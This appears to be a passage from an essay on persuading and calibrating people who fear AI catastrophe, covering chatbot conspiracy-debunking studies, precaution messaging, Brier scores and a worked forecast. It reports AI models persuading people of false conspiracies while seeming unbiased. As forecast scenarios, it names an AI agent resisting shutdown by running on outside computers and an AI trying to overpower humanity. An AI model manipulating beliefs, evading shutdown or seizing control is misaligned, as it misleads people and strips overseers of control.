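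People rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Belief fell by 16.8 points relative to the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group, and the effect had not detectably faded two months later. The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most people still believed the theory afterwards.

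Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises a notice that *Science* published about the study behind these figures. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months, but the 16.8- and 12.3-point figures predate the correction.

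Newer experiments with 2,193 other people support the main result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered:

| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
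| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One message written for that person | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning from the conversations was the only change that made a clear difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduced these beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human.

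The results for short replies and single messages are encouraging for anyone who wants to be brief. The short replies used about half as many words (588 per conversation instead of 1,226) but only a third fewer claims, because the AI mostly cut friendly remarks. However, the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. If each doubling of the number of claims adds about 2.6 points, as the experiments on British politics very roughly suggest, cutting 26 claims to 18 would reduce the effect by only about 1.4 points, too little for the experiment to detect. The single message was also short only in comparison with a conversation, and it answered reasons that the person had just written down, which a slogan can't do.

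The same method can make people believe things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People felt they learned more from the AI that misled them, and found it no more biased.

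Telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed at 11 points. When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. So these conversations move people toward the truth only if someone makes sure the claims in them are accurate.

### When nobody knows the answer

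An AI that argues the moon landing was real has the advantage of a known answer. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims in the 2024 conversations as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. A fact-checker could also check claims about today's AI systems, but could not rate as true or false the claim that a p(doom) of 20% is too high.

The closest test so far involved events that investigators were still trying to explain. Researchers recruited 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that conversations with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points, roughly half the drop seen with older theories. A 15-item fact sheet lowered it far less. When there was little evidence, the AI mostly warned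 people against jumping to conclusions and asked them to question their own reasons.

After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, the odds of expecting a cover-up were about half as high among people who had talked to the AI. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was inconclusive. In these cases there was already a fact to discover about who fired the shots and why, but no such fact exists yet for a forecast about AI in 2070.

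The Harvard event showed that conversation can move such a forecast. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates more also tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29), but that could happen whether or not their new estimates were more accurate.

Correcting the facts that a forecast depends on probably carries over. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% because of a rumour that a rogue AI already controls the power grid. Learning that the rumour is false should lower their estimate. Someone at 1% who thinks that no AI agent has ever broken into an outside system should raise theirs after reading about the incidents of 2026. Even with the facts right, the two may still disagree about what capable systems will do, which fact-checking can't settle.

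### Precautions that alarm and listening that doesn't persuade

Announcing a precaution can alarm people even when it is meant to reassure them. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) had 246 Austrians read that an international commission considered the limits on mobile-phone radiation adequate. Some also read about a precaution, such as keeping phone masts away from schools or the much stricter limits in Switzerland. They felt more threatened than those who didn't read about one.

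In a second experiment, 84 people read about local authorities who wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Reading this lowered their trust in health protection but had no clear effect on how threatened they felt. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* reports that later studies mostly agree that messages about precautions raise perceived risk. In one exception, any brochure about the radiation increased worry, even one about technical matters.

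The increase may be justified. If authorities are twice as likely to take precautions when a danger is real, someone who thought the danger 10% likely to be real should raise that to about 18% after hearing of a precaution. But people also need to know how much the precaution reduces the danger, and the texts did not include this. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* suggests asking about risk with and without protective behaviour, because a single rating doesn't show which one people have in mind. A writer on AI could likewise estimate the risk with and without a requirement that companies pass outside safety tests. Information about whether a remedy works also makes fear appeals more effective.

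Sympathetic listening is another popular recommendation. In a 2025 field experiment, trained canvassers had ten-minute video calls with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. Some canvassers told a moving story about an immigrant, some listened carefully and without judgement, some did both, and some did neither. Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* reports that the story changed attitudes and that its effect was still there five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive.

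Listening is still worthwhile for finding out what a frightened person believes. The success of the immigrant's story is a reason for caution, because one person's life is weak evidence about immigrants in general. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, an AI that used stories instead of facts did badly. Stories may change people's feelings about a group more than their beliefs about whether a claim is true.

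### Practising on questions that resolve

Calibration training can teach people to give better probabilities. They answer many questions, say how likely each answer is to be right, and then see how often they were right at each probability. Someone who is right only 70% of the time when they say 90% learns to give lower probabilities.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is:

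Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen costs more than twice as much as a 60% forecast, so overconfidence is expensive. Excessive caution costs something too. If an event's true probability is q, the score to expect from a forecast of p is:

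expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If someone believes an event has probability q but states p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower scores are better. The second term depends only on how predictable the event is. The first is zero when p equals q, so people get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% but says 90% to sound convincing should expect a score of 0.33 instead of 0.24.

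Training seems to help. In a large forecasting tournament in the 2010s, about an hour of instruction improved volunteers' Brier scores on world events by roughly 6% to 11%. But Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people who practised on one kind of question improved quickly, and that only part of the improvement carried over to other kinds.

The Brier score is also poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If extinction doesn't happen, those forecasts score 0.0009 and about 0.00001.

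### A reader at 95%

Suppose a frightened reader gives existential catastrophe from AI by the end of 2030 a probability of 95%. She splits the claim into steps, and judges each one as if the earlier ones were true:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that could overpower humanity exists in time | 60% | 60% |
| Such an AI tries to do so | 80% | 48% |
| People fail to stop it | 80% | 38% |
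| The loss is permanent and complete by the end of 2030 | 90% | 35% |

She would have to give each of the four steps about 98.7% to reach 95%. She then allows a 5% chance of catastrophe by another route, such as a biological weapon made with AI, if this one does not lead to it. That brings the total to about 38%.

The gap between 95% and 38% is a reason for her to ask where the 95% came from. She shouldn't simply switch to 38%, because people who multiply steps often underestimate how closely the steps are connected. She may think catastrophe is nearly certain eventually and have taken the year 2030 from a headline. If so, she might settle on 40% by 2030 and a much higher figure for 2100. If she finds good reasons to give every step 98% or more, she should stay near 95%.

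The exercise can also raise an estimate. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% but gives the same four steps probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and 50% gets 1.5%, fifteen times the original estimate. The sceptic should look for the mistake in the same way.

Next the reader writes down some signs with deadlines, and what each would do to her 40%:

| Sign | Deadline | Chance of it | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
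|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that an AI usually completes software projects that take a skilled person a month | June 2027 | 70% | 44% | 31% |
| Investigators confirm that an AI agent kept running on outside computers for a week after its developer tried to stop it | December 2027 | 30% | 54% | 34% |
| The United States and China sign a treaty with inspections of the largest AI projects | December 2028 | 15% | 15% | 44% |

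She chooses the first two percentages in each row. The last one follows from the conservation of expected evidence, which requires the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, to average 40%. After the first sign resolves, she has to recalculate the other rows from her new estimate.

Suppose that the testers do find such an AI, but neither of the other two things happens. The table compares her scores with those she would have got by writing down whatever felt right when she was at 95%:

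| Sign | Considered forecast | Score | Frightened forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Agent that keeps running | 30% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Treaty | 15% | 0.02 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Average | | 0.07 | | 0.27 |

Her considered forecasts do much better here, and the frightened ones do slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But if the agent had kept running, the considered forecasts would have averaged 0.20 and the frightened ones 0.004, a much better score. Three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck. She needs dozens, preferably including some on which she would score badly if she is too calm and others on which she would score badly if she is too frightened.

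Her estimate should also change as time passes. If she places half of her 40% in 2030 itself and the world reaches the start of that year safely, her estimate should fall to 25% even without other news, because she can rule out the 20% she gave to the earlier years (20 ÷ 80 = 25%). Someone who still feels 95% certain at that point can compare that feeling with what they wrote down.

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the same way, because people can score it only if extinction hasn't happened. A forecast of 0% would therefore always get the best score, even if the danger had been large and humanity had been lucky.

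The dated signs avoid this problem, but they measure a different skill. Someone who is good at predicting test results and treaties over two years may still be poor at judging how a superhuman system would behave. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. So readers could not use even a long run of good scores to judge whether 40% or 4% is closer to the truth.
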